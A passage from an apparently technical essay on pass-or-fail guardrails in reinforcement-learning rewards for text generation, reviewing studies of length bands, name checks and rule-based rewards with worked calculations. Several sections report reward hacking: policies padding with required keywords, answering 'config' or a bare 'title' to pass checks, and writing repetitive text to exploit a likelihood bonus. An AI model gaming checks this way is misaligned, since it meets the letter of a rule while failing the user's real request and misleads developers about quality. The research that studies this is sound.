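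Lu and colleagues also used search logs to decide how hard a query should be. The reward is 0 if the right theorem appears in the top five results, because nearly every request asks for at least five, so the user would see it. The reward rises until rank 30, since almost nobody asks for more results than that. Beyond rank 100 it drops to 0, because such queries tend to leave out the details that identify the theorem. They did not test other thresholds, since each test would have required retraining both models.

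A developer without suitable references can ask a strong model for a range. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model to write texts of thousands of words in response to requests from chat logs. Another language model, QwQ-32B, reads each request and predicts a suitable range. Its instructions include these rules:

- Both limits are multiples of 100, and the upper one is at most 12,000 words.
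- The range should ignore the most extreme 10% of cases and span no more than 3,000 words.
- If the request states a length, the range is 10% either side of it, so "a 2,000-word essay" gives 1,800 to 2,200.
- "At least 2,000 words" gives 2,000 to 2,200, and "no more than 2,000" gives 1,800 to 2,000.

An output inside the range gets a length score of 1. Below the range, the score is the output's length divided by the lower limit, so 900 words for the 2,000-word essay would score 0.5. Above the range, the score falls steadily to 0 at a maximum length.

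This method works for any request, but the ranges are a model's estimates. Even the 10% of cases it is told to ignore is not a percentile calculated from a collection of texts. One example in the prompt gives 6,000 to 10,000 words for an academic paper, which is wider than the 3,000 words allowed. Another prompt, which selects writing tasks, gives 0 to 300 words for a social media post, so an empty post would get full marks for length. If someone asks for at least 2,000 words, the score would already be falling at 2,500, even though they might be delighted with that length.

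Thresholds can also be based on the policy's outputs before training. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* uses a length penalty that compares each response with a real person's. Its settings were chosen after looking at responses from the fine-tuned model that was about to be trained. Many of the starting policy's outputs are then likely to fall within the accepted range, which gives training something to learn from. However, if the starting model writes too much, the range may include overlong responses.

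Sometimes the task sets the limit. In *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, Ichihara and Jinnai (2025) trained a model to write Japanese advertisements between a minimum and maximum number of characters. An advertisement gets 0 from the length check if it fits and −1 if it doesn't. Each prompt also had an example by an expert copywriter, but even these examples only "largely" satisfied the checks. A model trained to imitate them broke the length limit in 83 of 500 advertisements (17%), which Ichihara and Jinnai attribute to long product keywords. With GRPO and the checks, the rate was 2%. Setting the limit at a percentile of the experts' work would have been wrong here, because an advertisement that doesn't fit the space is unusable even if an expert wrote it.

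Other developers just pick a plausible number. The study of length control in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* allows text to be up to 10% shorter or longer than requested, as a common-sense reading of "about" that length.

### Several checks at once

Each additional guardrail rejects more good texts. If three checks each pass 98% of references and their failures are independent, 94% of references (0.98³) pass all three. With ten checks, 82% pass them all. To keep the overall pass rate at 98% with three checks, each would have to pass about 99.3% of references.

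Failures are rarely independent. If three checks each fail 2% of the reference texts, 98% of the texts pass all three when the same texts fail every check, and 94% pass when no text fails more than one. Independent failures would give about 94.1%, which is close to the worst case. The simplest way to find the actual pass rate is to run all the checks together on the references and count how many texts pass every one.

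Requirements can also conflict during training. When Ichihara and Jinnai added a check that each advertisement contained certain keywords, the number of advertisements over the length limit rose from 50 to 75 out of 2,500 under GRPO. It rose from 34 to 72 under their own method, which adjusts the weights of the rewards during training. Some of the keywords were long and used up much of the allowed length.

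A combined pass rate requires a figure for every check, and some checks are based on looser observation. *The Summary Loop* gives no percentage for how many human summaries break its ban on repeated three-word sequences. The finished models broke the rule in 2% of their summaries, but it's hard to say whether that is high or low without the human rate.

The rule also becomes stricter as texts get longer. A 46-word summary contains 44 three-word sequences, which can form 946 pairs. A 200-word text contains 198 sequences and 19,503 pairs, so it has about 20 times as many chances for an accidental repeat. A rule that rarely affects a good summary could therefore reject many good articles, so a developer who borrows it should recheck it on texts of the new length.

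### Is a range that suits human writers safe for a model?

The main objection to this kind of calibration is that it measures only one of two possible errors. The 98% figure shows how rarely the guardrail rejects a good text, but not how often a bad text passes, because the references contain few of them.

A human editor who makes a paragraph 40% longer has probably explained something difficult, but a policy may do so because extra words raise its score, and it can do this for every input. A check on individual texts can't prevent this, because if all of a policy's rewrites had a length ratio of 1.4, every one would pass, even though hardly any human rewrites are that long.

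*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a policy can gain by writing more. The researchers trained models to write step-by-step instructions, and a judging model decided whether each set contained a serious fault. In early tests, a wordier version that added nothing new could score higher. Across seven models, each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference went with 1.5% higher odds of passing, after allowing for the topic, the number of steps and the resources listed.

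If that relationship held during training, a policy that passed 40% of the time could reach about 47% by writing 20% more, and 58% by writing 50% more. This projection is rough because the relationship comes from models that nobody had trained to exploit the judge, but the training results are consistent with it. Without a length reward, the models' instructions grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the length of the references. An upper limit of 1.5, as in *Keep it Simple*, would have caught very little of this growth. A length reward tied to each reference kept the average ratio close to 1.

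A narrower band would help, but it would also reject more human rewrites. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a band that passes 90% of the Newsela rewrites instead of 98% would run from about 0.69 to 1.31. It would reject 4,000 human rewrites instead of 800, and the policy could still add 31% to every paragraph.

A model can exploit a minimum length in a similar way. Wu and colleagues found that, despite penalties for repetition, their model sometimes reached the required length by inserting slightly altered copies of earlier passages, which added nothing of value.

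The objection is correct about what the calibration can establish, but whether a policy moves to the edge of the band depends on the rest of the reward. Laban and colleagues' finished simplifier had an average ratio of 0.852, lower than the editors' 0.918 but well above the lower limit. Its salience term rewarded it for preserving content, which probably discouraged it from cutting more.

To estimate how many bad texts pass, a developer has to test the check on outputs from the policy itself. Lu and colleagues did this for a different pass-or-fail check in their reward, in which a language model decides whether a query matches its theorem. They collected 100 queries from both rounds of training. People had labelled 40 of them as mismatched and 60 as matching. The check wrongly accepted one of the 40 and wrongly rejected one of the 60. The results are encouraging, but sampling error matters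 here too, since one wrong acceptance in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%.

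## Does a guardrail shape behaviour only at its boundary?

A length band scores all passing texts the same, so it doesn't favour one length inside the band over another. It affects the policy's average length only because sampled lengths vary and some fall outside the band. The strength of this effect depends on how close the average is to a limit.

### The incentive near a limit

Suppose the compression ratios of the policy's rewrites of one paragraph follow a bell curve with mean μ, and let f be the curve's height (its density). If the band runs from a to b, the pass rate P is the area under the curve between a and b.

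If the mean rises by a small amount d, the whole curve shifts to the right. Texts with ratios just below a now pass, and they make up a share f(a) × d of all texts. Texts just below b now fail, and their share is f(b) × d. The pass rate therefore changes with the mean at the rate

f(a) − f(b).

Texts in the middle of the band don't appear in this formula. For the Newsela band of 0.6 to 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the values are:

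| Mean ratio | Pass rate | f(a) − f(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.04 |
| 1.05 | over 99.9% | 0 |

Raising the mean by 0.01 adds 2.4 percentage points to the pass rate when the mean is 0.7, but only 0.04 points when it is 0.9. The incentive to raise the mean is just as weak at 0.3, where almost every text fails.

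The formula describes an average over very many texts. In a real run with a mean of 0.9, about one text in 740 fails, so only about 1% of groups of eight contain a failing text for the model to learn from.

### Where the average settles

If the reward also includes a continuous term that favours brevity, a text at the lower limit scores 0.5, and the score falls by c = 0.5 for each unit of extra length. A text of length 0.8 therefore scores 0.4, and one of length 1.0 scores 0.3. A zeroing guardrail sets the score to 0 outside the band.

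Lowering the mean has two effects on the expected reward. The passing texts get shorter, which adds c × P per unit. Some texts also cross the lower limit and lose their whole score s(a), which costs s(a) × f(a) per unit. The upper limit is too far away to matter here. The mean stops moving when the gain and the loss are equal:

s(a) × f(a) = c × P.

With a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens at a mean of 0.77, which is 1.7 standard deviations above the limit. About 5% of texts still fail at that point, because the reward gained by shortening the other 95% offsets the reward lost to failures.

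The resting point moves if the policy becomes less random:

| Standard deviation | Distance above the limit, in standard deviations | Mean ratio | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.7% |

This change increases the expected reward at the resting point, from 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.44 with 0.05. The texts can therefore keep getting shorter during training even though the reward function stays the same. The failure rate also falls, so a developer who watches only that number would see an improvement.

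With a fixed penalty δ, the condition becomes δ × f(a) = c. A penalty of 0.5 puts the mean at 0.77, and a penalty of 2 puts it at 0.84. Quadrupling the penalty raises the mean by only 0.07 because a bell curve falls quickly away from its centre.

These examples treat the policy as a bell curve that can only shift or narrow. A language model can also learn to stop writing very short texts without lengthening the rest. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty covers this case. It multiplies each text's starting probability by exp(r/β), so the guardrail does not change the odds between two passing texts, which depend only on their starting probabilities and continuous scores.

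A guardrail can still change the average length a great deal. Suppose the starting model has a mean ratio of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the brevity score keeps rising as the ratio falls below 0.6. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the best policy has a mean of 0.775 without the guardrail and 0.784 with it. With β at 0.01, the mean is 0.40 without it and 0.64 with it. Here the guardrail prevents a collapse, but most of the texts are only slightly longer than the minimum.

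### Overshooting the limit

A policy that settles close to a limit can also cross it, because each update has a finite size. Suppose one update lowers the mean by 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean falls from 0.77 to 0.67 and three quarters of the texts still pass. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it falls from 0.65 to 0.55 and only about 0.5% pass, so about 96% of groups of eight texts contain no passing text to learn from.

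*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studied a reward of this shape in simulated auctions. The policy bid against a rival that always bid 5. Bids below 5 won nothing, and winning bids cost more the higher they were, so the best bid was just above 5. The policy's bids initially averaged 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues tested an actor-critic method, in which a second network estimates future rewards. At a middle learning rate, all three runs improved substantially, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. With REINFORCE, a simpler method that weights each update by the reward received, all three runs at the lowest learning rate improved briefly and then collapsed. Limiting the size of each parameter update kept REINFORCE at a high reward in every run. Some actor-critic runs still collapsed with this limit, and near one collapse the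 second network wrongly estimated higher rewards for losing bids than for winning ones.

The experiments show that this kind of collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in text generation. The networks were tiny, and GRPO limits how far each update can raise or lower a token's probability, which should make large jumps less likely.

After an overshoot, the form of the guardrail affects what training does next. With zeroing, increasing the average length always raises the expected reward in the example above, even if only slightly. With a fixed penalty, the brevity score still counts for failing texts, so shorter failing texts score higher. At a penalty of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, once the mean length falls below about 0.36, almost no texts pass and training shortens them further.

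### Did the summarizer and the simplifier end up at their limits?

The summarizer with a 10-word limit soon learned to use its full allowance, and its final average was 9.7 words. Its coverage score rises with length, and nothing in its reward penalizes extra words within the limit. Laban and colleagues trained it for ten days on one graphics processor. For about the first two days it learned to copy from the article, and after that it raised coverage while fluency stayed roughly constant.

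If the average and the limit use the same word count, at least 70% of the summaries were exactly ten words long, because each shorter summary was at least one word under the limit. The cap made longer summaries impossible, so the policy didn't need to leave a margin for overruns. It only had to end each summary in time to avoid the penalty for a missing end token.

The longer summarizer, with a limit of about 45 words, is harder to judge. Its summaries averaged 47.0 words on test articles, which is over the limit, but that figure comes from the table with the higher of the paper's two word counts for human summaries. If the count in that table inflates the model and human averages equally, the model's summaries really averaged about 37 words.

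The simplifier settled much further from its limits, at an average ratio of 0.852 compared with the editors' 0.918, and its salience term probably helped. Even so, it had a coverage of 0.640, below the editors' 0.754, and Laban and colleagues think the compression probably contributed to the gap.

But the average alone can't rule out an effect from the guardrail. In the brevity example, a policy with a standard deviation of 0.2 also settles at 0.85, with 10% of its texts failing. We would need the spread of the simplifier's lengths or its failure rate to tell the two explanations apart, and the paper gives neither.

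Laban and colleagues suggest that adjusting the guardrail could make the model compress less. By the formula above, if the standard deviation is 0.1, raising the lower limit from 0.6 to 0.7 would make the incentive to write longer text about 7.5 times as strong at the current average. Under the bell-curve assumption from the previous section, it would also raise the share of editors' rewrites that are too short from 1% to about 6%.

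Their reading experiment shows why a text's position inside the band matters. On average, people took 143 seconds to answer questions using the model's texts and 163 seconds using the editors' texts. But the model's texts were 13% shorter than the originals, while the editors' were 8% longer. Adjusted for length, the speed-up was 15% with the editors' texts and 6% with the model's. Both average lengths pass the guardrail, so it could not have steered the model towards the editors' longer explanations.

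### A bonus that rises inside the band

In *LenGuard-GPC*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a policy from settling at the minimum length. They trained a model to answer questions about several pictures of one scene. One part of the reward compares the model's predictions with those it makes when given a hint, and deducts the difference at every token, so a shorter response usually loses less, whatever its quality.

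A flat bonus for any response above a minimum length would offset this, but they warn that responses could then cluster at the minimum. Their bonus instead rises from 0.25 at 160 tokens to 0.30 at 360, then stays there until 768. Responses shorter than 160 tokens or longer than 768 get no bonus.

Most of the bonus still comes in one jump at 160 tokens. After that, each token adds only 0.00025, while the deduction is 0.005 times the difference between the predictions. If the bonus is added at full weight, writing more increases the total reward only when the average difference is below 0.05 per token.

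Tao and colleagues did not test a flat bonus, so their warning about clustering remains a prediction. Removing the length bonus lowered accuracy on MMSI, a test with several images per question, from 36.1% to 33.5%. This result supports having a bonus but is not evidence for this particular shape.

The finished model's responses averaged 262 tokens on MMSI and 122 on ViewSpatial, the only two tests with reported lengths. ViewSpatial includes simpler questions about single images. A typical response on that test fell below the 160-token minimum and would have earned no length bonus in training, so the minimum did not carry over to different questions.

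### What happens when the limits change

Researchers at Apple tested several bands in otherwise similar training runs. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models to write detailed image captions using three continuous rewards:

- precision, the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image;
- recall, the share of the claims in a reference caption that the new caption covers;
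- linguistic quality, a language model's rating of clarity, fluency and coherence.

The band applies to the caption's length divided by the reference's length, both in tokens. It has a lower and an upper limit because a policy can raise precision by writing less and recall by writing more. Outside the band, the linguistic reward becomes 0, but precision and recall still count. The training code normalizes each reward separately, as in GDPO.

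Ye and colleagues evaluated the captions in three ways. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, and CaptionQA measures how well a caption helps a model answer questions about the image. The third measure, from *CapArena* (2025), uses GPT-4o to compare captions of 600 images with captions from three baseline models. The score rises by 1 for each win and falls by 1 for each loss. *BalCapRL* appears to report this score on a scale from −100 to 100.

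They first compared the band with two alternatives, using a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| No length penalty | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Linear penalty | 52.7 | 72.7 | −33.0 | 90 |
| Band, 0.5 to 2 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |

Without a length penalty, the captions became shorter than the starting model's, probably because short captions contain fewer mistakes. The band reversed this and gave the best results on two of the three measures.

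The linear penalty is 0 within an acceptable range of lengths and grows with the distance outside it. Ye and colleagues argue that a linear penalty can draw captions towards the reference length too early, but this formula gives captions no incentive to move towards that length once they are inside the range. Length alone also doesn't explain the results well, because captions with the linear penalty were only slightly longer than those without one and scored almost 14 points higher on DCScore. The paper doesn't report the strength of the penalty or the range used in this run.

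The next experiments varied the limits. The last column shows the average caption length divided by the upper limit, a ratio that would stay constant if caption length grew in proportion to that limit.

| Band | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length | Length / upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 | 27 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 | 121 | 121 |
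| 0.5 to 2 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 | 102 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 | 104 |
| 0.5 to 4 | 55.4 | 75.9 | −54.0 | 322 | 81 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 54.8 | 75.5 | −72.0 | 355 | 71 |
| 0.5 to 6 | 54.5 | 75.8 | −36.7 | 280 | 47 |

With a lower limit of 0.5, raising the upper limit from 1 to 3 increased the average caption length from 121 to 313. Length then levelled off, so something other than the upper limit must have stopped the growth. Ye and colleagues also removed the linguistic reward, so the band had nothing to set to zero, and captions averaged 375. Precision and recall alone apparently produce captions of about that length.

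The lower limit had a more surprising effect. The bands 0 to 3 and 0.5 to 3 differ only in how they treat very short captions, yet the average length was 80 with the first and 313 with the second. Adding the 0.5 limit led the policy to write captions far longer than the limit required.

The linguistic reward probably explains part of this. Its instructions penalize unnecessary detail and overloaded sentences, so short captions can score well. The lower limit removes that reward from the shortest captions, and recall could then make captions longer until the upper limit or some other term stopped them. So a guardrail acts only through texts near its limits at any one moment, but it can determine which direction the policy takes over a whole training run.

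The reference lengths would help test this explanation, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives them, and the paper doesn't state the unit of its average lengths. If most captions passed when the upper limit was 1, the references averaged at least about 121 in that unit. For a caption of 80 to fall below the lower limit of 0.5, its reference would have to be longer than 160. With references that long, the averages of 203 and 313 would be well below their upper limits of 320 and 480. The upper limit would then have affected the average even when the average was well below it, which is possible if caption lengths vary widely.

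Some differences in the table are noise. Raising the upper limit from 5 to 6 should not shorten captions, but the average length fell from 355 to 280 and the CapArena score rose by 35 points. With 600 comparisons, sampling error is only about 4 points, so most of that rise probably comes from differences between training runs. The band from 0.5 to 2 also appears in two tables with the same DCScore and length but CapArena scores of −12.0 and −19.0, which suggests that the judge scored one model twice.

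The effect of the lower limit is much clearer. Both settings without a lower limit produced captions of about 80, while captions from all six bands with a lower limit of 0.5 averaged between 121 and 355.

The upper limit mattered more for how the captions read than for how much they told the reader. Raising it from 2 to 3 improved DCScore by 2 points and CaptionQA by 0.6, but lowered the CapArena score by 44. The more likely reason for the drop is that the captions were repetitive or full of lists, as Ye and colleagues suggest for the model trained without the linguistic reward. A general dislike of long captions is unlikely to explain it, because in *CapArena* choosing the longer caption agreed with human judgments 58.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% agreement between annotators.

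A length band can't correct every fault of this kind. Without the rule that claims must refer to something a person could point to, the model filled its captions with remarks about mood and composition. These captions had an average length of 240, shorter than those from several other runs, but their CapArena score was −85.7.

For their final models, Ye and colleagues kept the band at 0.5 to 2 and gave precision a lower weight. The 3-billion-parameter model's average caption length rose from 131 to 175, and its CapArena score reached −3.8. Average length rose from 136 to 192 for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, and from 74 to 124 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. In a separate run that added the three rewards together and used plain GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter model's captions averaged only 96. The starting model, the other rewards and the training method therefore strongly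 influenced how long each policy's captions became.

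## Which bad outputs pass the check?

A guardrail catches only the fault its rule describes, so a policy can pass nearly every check and still write badly. For example, a length band accepts nonsense of the right length, and a check for unfamiliar names accepts false statements about familiar ones.

### Broken text of an acceptable length

Laban and colleagues retrained their simplifier with one continuous reward term removed at a time, apparently keeping the guardrails in place. The resulting models show how bad outputs can pass the check. The table compares them with the full model and the Newsela editors' rewrites. Lexile is a reading-level scale that the reward did not use.

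| Version | SARI | Paragraphs made easier on the Lexile scale | Compression ratio | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela editors | – | 79% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Full model | 0.709 | 72% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| No fluency term | 0.718 | 95% | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| No salience term | 0.695 | 65% | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No simplicity term | 0.672 | 23% | 0.92 | 0.81 |

All the average ratios are well within the 0.6 to 1.5 band. The model without the simplicity term matched the editors' average length almost exactly, but it made fewer than a quarter of its paragraphs easier to read.

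The model without the fluency term wrote in broken fragments, but it has the best SARI, Lexile and coverage figures of the four. Its version of the Mars rover passage has 29 words to the source's 36, a ratio of 0.81, and every name in it comes from the source, so both guardrails should pass it. Laban and colleagues explain that this model learned to join high-scoring phrases, which inflates automatic measures. Despite the misplaced full stops, many of the phrases still match the editors' wording. A developer who relied on the guardrails and these scores would choose this model, although reading one paragraph of its output would reveal the problem.

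The model without the salience term shortened the same passage to 32 words, a ratio of 0.89. It left out the 3,000 days, the reason for the article. It also wrote that "the team" captured the panorama, but in the source the rover did. "The team" is not a name, so the inaccuracy guardrail has nothing to compare with the source.

### The right names in the wrong places

The inaccuracy guardrail doesn't check how a text connects its entities. One article in the reading experiment reports that libraries in St. Louis originally scheduled 70 camps, of which 54 "were held virtually". A rewrite that swapped these numbers would pass, because both appear in the source.

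The finished simplifier made a different mistake with this sentence. It wrote that 54 camps "were held mostly", which is garbled and leaves out that the camps took place online. A librarian in Washington had said, "We didn't used to do videos a lot", meaning that the staff now made many. The simplifier changed this to "We didn't do videos a lot", still in quotation marks, which removes the contrast with the present but adds no new name.

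Reinforcement learning may not have caused these errors. A version of GPT-2 trained on the editors' examples without reinforcement learning also wrote "held mostly", and it changed "global coronavirus pandemic" to "global cough". The underlying model was weak, and the guardrail could not detect errors of this kind.

The same guardrail also rejects sound rewrites, such as one that replaces La Paz with Bolivia. A developer can move the limits of a length band to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, but the name check has no such setting. Accepting Bolivia would require information about where La Paz is, and rejecting the swapped camp numbers would require interpreting the sentence.

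Laban and colleagues call the check "rudimentary" and report that their trained models still produce non-factual simplifications. They suggest borrowing fact-checking methods from research on summarization. They don't measure how often the check passes inaccurate rewrites or rejects good ones, so it's unclear how any gain in accuracy compares with the loss of good rewrites.

### Broken rules and faults without a rule

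The Summary Loop reports that, after training, 2% of summaries still contained a repeated three-word sequence, 5% lacked an end token and 2.5% triggered the check for sentence templates. The policy had not fully learned to follow these rules.

Laban and colleagues also looked for faults that the rules did not cover. The first author read 200 randomly chosen summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system had written them. One system was the team's own, and the other two had learned from human-written summaries.

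| | Pointer-Generator with Coverage | Bottom-Up | Summary Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the article | 11% | 31% | 24% |
| Has an ungrammatical sentence | 7% | 15% | 18% |
| Average length of copied passages, in words | 25.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |

At most 9.5% of the Summary Loop's summaries triggered a guardrail, assuming no summary triggered more than one. At least 24% contained a serious error. If the trigger rates also hold for the sample checked for errors, at least 14.5% of the summaries passed all three checks despite containing a serious error. The true share is probably higher, because some summaries must have been ungrammatical but accurate, and many guardrail violations must have occurred in summaries without these errors.

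One article reported that religious weddings had fallen out of favour in Britain, but its summary said that couples were "opting for religious ceremonies". None of the three guardrails checks meaning. Another summary, about the singer Bobby Brown's daughter, ends with "She is the same condition." It repeats no three-word sequence and ends with a full stop, so it would probably pass too.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A larger penalty might reduce the share of summaries with repeated phrases below 2%, and a developer could find the remaining ones by running the same check on the finished model's output. But a larger penalty wouldn't change the reward for the summary about weddings if it passes the checks, because the penalty applies only to violations.

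Comparison with the other systems suggests that the guardrails did not cause these errors. Bottom-Up had no such reward and contradicted its articles slightly more often, though with 200 summaries each, the 7-point difference could be chance. Pointer-Generator made far fewer errors, but it copied passages of 25 words on average, which gave it few chances to make them. The Summary Loop had more chances because it merged and reworded sentences much more often.

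### Training on rules alone

In some recent work on instruction following, checks make up the entire reward. Each prompt combines a request with requirements that a program can test, such as a minimum length, a layout or a list of keywords. The policy earns points for each requirement it meets instead of losing points for each one it fails, but the advantages are the same.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, in this way. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on the IFEval test, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, their new test with 58 kinds of requirement absent from the training data. But its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges general answers. Scores on mathematics and knowledge tests changed by only a point or two, so the decline was mainly in open-ended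 answers.

One example combines a question about the best price for a shop's flowers with unrelated requirements: the answer must have at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords and highlight six sections. The output repeats the required words in bold and doesn't address the question at all. The minimum length made the answer longer but no more useful.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in more detail in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They used GRPO with groups of eight to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with every requirement met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a language model's rating of how well the answers served the original request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

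Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, because a strict rule can exclude the best answer. Yoon and colleagues' results allow a test of this explanation. Quality fell by 2.05 points when the starting model had failed the check and the trained model passed. It still fell by 1.26 points when both passed, even though the starting model's better answers had already passed the check.

In one case, the user asked what a piece of code does and added that no word should appear more than five times. The starting model explained the code in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7 out of 10. The trained model answered "config", which also passed but scored 1 out of 10. Explaining the code did not raise the reward, and each extra word risked breaking the rule. The smallest model's average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152 during training. Keyword quotas and minimum lengths push the policy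 towards padding instead.

The problem may extend beyond small experiments. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models, with each pair made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks that included such requirements. In every pair, the later model met more requirements but got lower quality ratings. The other tasks in the mixture may have contributed to these changes.

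Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, counted shortcuts directly by writing trap prompts that invite known ones. For example, a prompt might ask for a blog title between double angle brackets, and the model might return only the word "title" between the brackets. Other traps catch dummy list entries and single letters repeated to reach a required count. The traps never affected the reward, so the policy had no incentive to learn to evade them.

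When scripts alone determined the reward, the policy took shortcuts on up to 66% of the traps. These prompts were designed to elicit shortcuts, so the rate on ordinary requests is probably lower. In their main comparison, Guo and colleagues added a language model to judge whether the answer did what the user wanted, and they rewarded only answers that passed both this judge and the other checks. This lowered the shortcut rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

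### A summarizer trained only on length

In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) isolated the effect of a length guardrail. In their system, one model reasons about a mathematics problem. Roughly every 4,000 tokens, a second model summarizes the latest reasoning in at most 512 tokens, and the first model continues from there.

The summarizer's reward has two parts. One is a continuous score for how well the summary preserves the first model's predictions about what comes next in its reasoning. The other is a guardrail that subtracts 1 if the summary reaches the token limit. Cao and Xie compared the full reward with the guardrail alone on 90 AIME problems, with 32 attempts at each.

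| Summarizer | Summaries that hit the limit | Median length in tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.6% | 502 | 55.3% |
| Untrained, asked to write less, with a limit of 1,024 tokens | 31.8% | 513 | 54.6% |
| Trained on the guardrail alone | 1.7% | 139 | 48.1% |
| Trained on the full reward | 24.5% | 419 | 59.3% |

The summarizer trained on the guardrail alone almost never broke the rule, but it lowered accuracy by 7 points compared with no training. The summarizer trained on the full reward gave the best results, even though it broke the rule in a quarter of its summaries. Better compliance doesn't explain its success, because the prompted version hit its limit nearly as rarely and brought no improvement.

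The median summary was 139 tokens, much shorter than necessary, since a 500-token summary would also have passed the guardrail. The reward did not penalize further shortening. Even at a failure rate of 1.7%, about 13% of groups of eight summaries contain at least one that hits the limit, and training on each of those groups makes long summaries less likely.

Short summaries also lose information that the first model needs. In a separate test, Cao and Xie measured the share of numbers and other facts from the reasoning that appeared in summaries written by an untrained 4-billion-parameter model. The share was 22% with a 512-token limit and 11% with a 128-token limit. Training on the full reward raised the share to 27% at the 512-token limit.

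The main comparison shows that the length rule could not produce the improvement by itself. Whether the rule contributed is still unclear, because the comparison doesn't include a summarizer trained on the continuous part of the reward alone.

### Can the rest of the reward make up for this?

Developers can fairly reply that they use guardrails only to remove known faults, which takes almost no computation, and rely on the continuous terms or a stronger judge for everything else, including quality. *VerIF* (2025) explicitly describes this division, with code to check requirements such as length and a reasoning model to check requirements such as style. The experiments with rules alone omit the second part, so they exaggerate the problems that would arise in a simplifier that also has fluency and salience terms.

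Pyatkin and colleagues tested the reply by adding a reward model. If V is the reward from the checks and S is the reward model's score, the new reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7,
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less,
- V if V is 0 or less.

The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, close to the original 33.5, but IFEval reached only 86.1 instead of 92.2, and IFBench reached 30 instead of 44.6. This run was stopped after 1,100 steps, so shorter training may account for some of the difference. The formula can also still reward meeting requirements more than quality. If each requirement is worth 1 point, a poor answer that meets three gets 2.5, and a good answer that meets one gets 2.

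A continuous term can also make things worse. Yoon and colleagues tried a bonus for answers to which the starting model gave a high probability when prompted with the request without the requirements, hoping to favour text that responds to the request. The table shows their results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on IFBench.

| Training | All requirements met | Quality out of 10 | Average length in tokens |
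|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Rules alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Rules and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Rules and likelihood band | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| Band without its lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| Band without its upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |

With the bonus, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Quality fell further than with the rules alone.

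Their solution was a band of average log-probabilities, set separately for each prompt. Before training, the starting model answers the prompt once with the requirements and once without them. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, both measured without the requirements, become the lower and upper limits. An answer inside the band gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one requirement. An answer below the band keeps only the reward from the rules, and one above it gets a total reward of 0.

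The upper limit is therefore a zeroing guardrail, so a pass-or-fail check can help protect quality if it measures something related to quality. However, the band reduced the gain in rule-following from 19 percentage points to less than 7. A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. Raising beta from 0.001 to 0.05 returned quality to 3.98, but the model met all the requirements on only 23.0% of prompts, barely more than before training.

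Another approach is to keep adding rules as new faults appear, as Laban and colleagues did by hand for the Summary Loop. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Every five training steps, a language model examines 32 recent outputs for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward highly, and can add one new pass-or-fail rule. A smaller model checks every output against the current rules, and each violation lowers the reward by 0.5. This method takes far more computation than counting words.

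Models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing with the reward model alone kept getting higher scores from it, but their results on independent tests eventually declined. Adding the rules raised the average counselling test score over the last quarter of training from 3.39 to 3.84, and the average writing score from 56.0 to 60.8.

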